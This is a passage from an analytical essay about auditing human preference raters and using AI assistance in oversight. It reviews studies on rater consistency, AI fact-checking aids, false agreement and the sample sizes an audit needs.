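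These results show that weighting can help, at least for models with up to 8 billion parameters, but not that it finds the right raters. Raters count as reliable if they are close to the consensus that the method infers, so if most raters favour long answers, someone who ignores length may look unreliable. The method also discards ties, which probably include many of the legitimate disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found in the same two datasets. Because HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, Huang and colleagues had to use each rating's position in the data as a stand-in for a person.

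A simpler remedy, dropping the MultiPref pairs about which raters had said they were least confident, raised Llama's Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's. Asking raters how sure they are takes very little effort, but dropping these pairs also slightly lowered the model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

### Using AI to make people more consistent

The strongest argument for auditing and extending oversight together is that AI can find and reduce inconsistencies that people miss. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) tested this with 643 people who estimated the prices of 30 New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates. Some reviewed them alone, some saw a statistical model's predictions, and some compared pairs of apartments that an algorithm had chosen.

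| How people reviewed their estimates | Average reduction in error | Average reduction in distance from the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| One by one, without help | No significant change | No significant change |
| One by one, with predicted prices | $104,863 | $122,188 |
| In pairs chosen by an algorithm | $33,132 | $26,486 |

When people looked again without help, it made almost no difference, which suggests that telling raters to double-check may be a poor remedy. Machine advice made people more accurate and more consistent. But the model giving the advice was trained on real prices, and there is no equivalent ground truth for whether a chatbot's answer is suitably warm.

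The paired review is more relevant to chatbots because it doesn't need correct answers. The algorithm had learned which apartment in a pair most people thought was more expensive, and it picked pairs that the participant had ordered differently. It did not reveal the disagreement, and participants who were told about it did no better than those who weren't. However, the preparation took a lot of work, with 20 people judging each of 1,000 pairs, for a total of 20,000 comparisons.

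Paired review made people more accurate because the crowd was mostly right. The algorithm's predictions matched the true price order 88.5% of the time. If the crowd had shared a bias, the same procedure would have pulled people towards it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that paired review suits settings where explicit advice might silence minority opinions. That seems optimistic, since showing people only the pairs on which they differ from the majority is a strong hint. The researchers propose studying an algorithm that instead picks pairs contradicting the rater's own earlier choices, which would put less pressure on minority views.

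They also report a pilot on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, in which advice had no significant effect on consistency. The advice was only 58% accurate. It increased agreement on some cases but also led some people to abandon correct answers they had already given.

### False uniformity

Raters can agree more often without becoming more accurate, so a developer who measures only agreement can see an improvement where there is none. Suppose two raters are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 62.5% of the time. If both then get an AI assistant that is also right 75% of the time, with mistakes independent of theirs, and each copies it on a random half of the questions, they will agree 72% of the time but still be right only 75% of the time.

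Some recent trials measured more than one of these. In *iSight* (2026), eight pathologists assessed stained tissue, then could revise their assessments after seeing an AI model's. Their average kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.70. The AI was more accurate than the pathologists both before and after they saw its assessment, so moving towards it probably helped in many cases. With a weaker model, the same rise in kappa could have come from copying its mistakes.

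Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark events in surveillance-style videos and label each event as normal or abnormal. AI suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made people agree more with one another, but hardly changed how closely they matched a consensus of six people. That consensus included the labels being tested, so the comparison can't show whether accuracy improved.

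The researchers measured disagreement about when an event began and ended separately from disagreement about what it was. The variety of labels changed only slightly, and they conclude that people mostly used the suggestions as a starting point for timing. A chatbot developer could similarly separate, for example, disagreement about whether an answer states the right dose from disagreement about how cautious it should be. Assistance that reduces disagreement about the dose is probably useful, but a sudden drop in disagreement about caution should be a warning.

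The information the assistant shows people also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict on each sentence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters.

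The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. For the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower, they used the human majority verdict instead. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Different groups of raters then saw different parts of the AI's work. Seeing only its search results and quotations raised individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from raters who had seen only the evidence.

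In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone. A developer who tested assistance only once, before launch, could therefore keep using it after it had started to reduce accuracy. This is a strong argument for repeating the audit as oversight expands.

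The trial also weakens the case for waiting, because developers can't learn how raters respond to assistance until they try it. But the trial's correct answers were labels from human raters whom the researchers describe as high-quality. Without such labels, nobody could have told which form of assistance was misleading people.

AI assistance may also help people least on the most complex tasks. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025), people answered questions about banks' public disclosures. Their accuracy was 52.9% without AI, 58.9% with an AI tool's output and 65.9% when they could interact with the tool. The interactive version raised accuracy from 66.7% to 90.0% on the least complex questions, but only from 34.5% to 40.7% on the most complex ones, where the non-interactive version didn't help.

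### Relying less on human ratings

For some tasks, developers can avoid raters by using rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. This removes the problems of raters getting tired, reinterpreting their instructions or preferring bold text. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preference data may become less important as these methods spread. But they argue that preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, and that people still decide what counts as acceptable, even for models trained to reason.

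Human preferences can also enter training indirectly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the history of Tulu 3, a family of openly available models. Its last training stage used checkable rewards and added no new preference labels, but the value model for that stage, which estimates how well an answer is likely to score, started from a reward model trained on preferences. GPT-4o had also supplied preference ratings for an earlier stage. Any bias GPT-4o had absorbed from its own raters could have reached Tulu 3 through those ratings, even though the raters never saw Tulu 3's answers, but nobody has shown that this happened.

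Written rules are the other alternative. The long definitions tested at Cisco made AI judges agree much more often, but people still had to settle cases where two rules conflicted. Explicit rules make a developer's choices easier to inspect, and fewer people's habits can affect the labels. But a rule-writer's mistake affects every answer the judge scores. The audit then needs to cover the rule-writers and the people who check the judge's verdicts.

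### A minimum audit

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection about cost by suggesting small sets of repeated items and targeted checks. They leave open how small an audit can be and still improve the data. A basic audit could combine repeated items, a second panel, dated guidelines, stored individual ratings and a retraining comparison.

The repeated items measure random error. A developer would choose them at random in advance, return them to the same raters in a later session, and count both the unchanged and the changed judgments. Swapping the order of the two answers in some repeats, and rewording the prompt in others, would show whether presentation affects raters' judgments. The developer would need to analyze repeats separately if the guidelines changed between sessions.

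To estimate an inconsistency rate $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, the number of independent repeats is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a rate of about 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 246. Repeats from one rater aren't independent, though, because some people are more consistent than others. If each rater supplies $m$ repeats, the total must be larger by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how alike one rater's repeats are. With $\rho$ at 0.1, an illustrative value, the requirements are:

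| Repeats per rater | Total repeats needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | about 345 | 69 |
| 10 | about 470 | 47 |
| 50 | about 1,450 | 29 |

Asking many raters for a few repeats each is much more efficient. With only 20 raters, no number of repeats would be enough, because 20 people can never provide more information than 200 independent repeats. This assumes that the 20 stand in for a larger workforce. If they are the whole workforce, the developer can measure each of them. These totals are for one kind of task, so a developer who wants separate figures for medical and legal questions needs a full sample of each. Detecting a change takes slightly larger samples. For an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 20% to 30%, the developer would need about 290 independent repeats before the change and another 290 after it.

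The cost is small compared with a large labelling project. For InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts, 470 repeats would equal 1.4%.

The second panel should look for biases that repeat ratings miss. Its members should differ from the original raters in a relevant way, such as having medical training or belonging to the group that will use the product. They should judge a shared sample without seeing the first ratings or the AI's suggestions. Baltay and colleagues' panel shows why the second panel also needs a reliability check. If its members disagree with one another as much as with the original raters, the comparison can show that the answer is uncertain, but not who is wrong. Interviewing a few people from each group about what they took "helpful" to mean could reveal differences that the scores would not explain.

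Dated guidelines and individual ratings are easy to keep but often impossible to recover later. Developers should record a rater code, the time, the guideline version and the order in which the answers appeared with each label. Without rater codes, they can't properly estimate rater severity or reliability. When a rule changes, having people relabel a sample under the new version would show how much of the old data still applies.

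Records of working conditions would also let researchers test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's idea that stressed raters favour emotionally validating answers. They predict that this preference grows with exposure to distressing material. Outsiders can't test that without companies' records of what raters saw, how long they worked and which tasks they did before. It would count against the idea if labels stayed steady over time, after allowing for topics, model versions and guideline changes.

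They also propose a pilot that outsiders could run, with 200 prompts and at least five answers to each from three versions of Tulu 3. It would test whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether strain on raters caused any difference. The proposal is a good reason to store times and task histories, but since they report no results, it is not a good reason to delay a new form of oversight.

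The last part of the audit tests whether the problems it found affect a model. A developer would train one reward model on the original ratings and another on the corrected ones, for example with unstable ratings removed. A third, trained after removing the same number of ratings at random, would show whether it mattered which ratings were removed or only how many. Each version needs several training runs, because results vary by chance. The test set should come from the second panel, so that it doesn't reflect the original raters' biases. If the reward models differ, training a small policy with each would show whether the difference affects the answers users see.

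### When to wait

Waiting makes the most sense when an error would affect many people, the usual tests couldn't reveal it, and the existing system is safe enough to keep using in the meantime.

| Use | Wait for the audit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI judge replaces raters on medical or self-harm answers | Yes | Experts disagree, and agreement with the old raters can hide a shared bias |
| A new source of user feedback trains a widely used chatbot | Before release, but not before experiments | Optimisation can magnify a small bias, as may have happened with GPT-4o |
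| Raters see search results when checking facts | No | The developer can measure accuracy against verified answers |
| A tool asks raters to recheck choices that contradict their earlier ones | No | Raters keep the final decision, and the results are useful for the audit |
| Automated tests score computer code | No | The tests need checking more than the raters do |
| An AI monitor reads outputs that nobody would otherwise review | No | Waiting would leave the outputs with no review at all |

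An audit shouldn't become an excuse for indefinite delay. Before it starts, the developer could set a deadline and decide which results would stop the extension. A 20% inconsistency rate might not be reason enough if the inconsistencies have no clear direction, but the extension probably should stop if a second panel of doctors consistently rejects answers that the original raters preferred.

Supporters of auditing first still have to show that it produces better models. The most direct evidence would be a comparison in which one team spends part of its budget on an audit, another spends the same amount on more ratings, and an independent panel judges both teams' models.

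People who want to audit human review while extending AI-assisted oversight need trials in which raters' agreement rises and so does their accuracy, measured against labels that neither the assistant nor its training data influenced. The trials should also run long enough for raters to gain experience, and show that people with minority views still express them. The apartment study meets the first condition, but each person took part only once and the task had a correct answer.

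Developers who want to rely less on raters would have to show that training on checkable tasks also improves the behaviour that raters used to judge, such as how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. If they have an AI judge apply written rules instead, people outside the team that drafted the rules would need to confirm that its verdicts match what the rules were meant to achieve. That check would still depend on human ratings, though probably far fewer.
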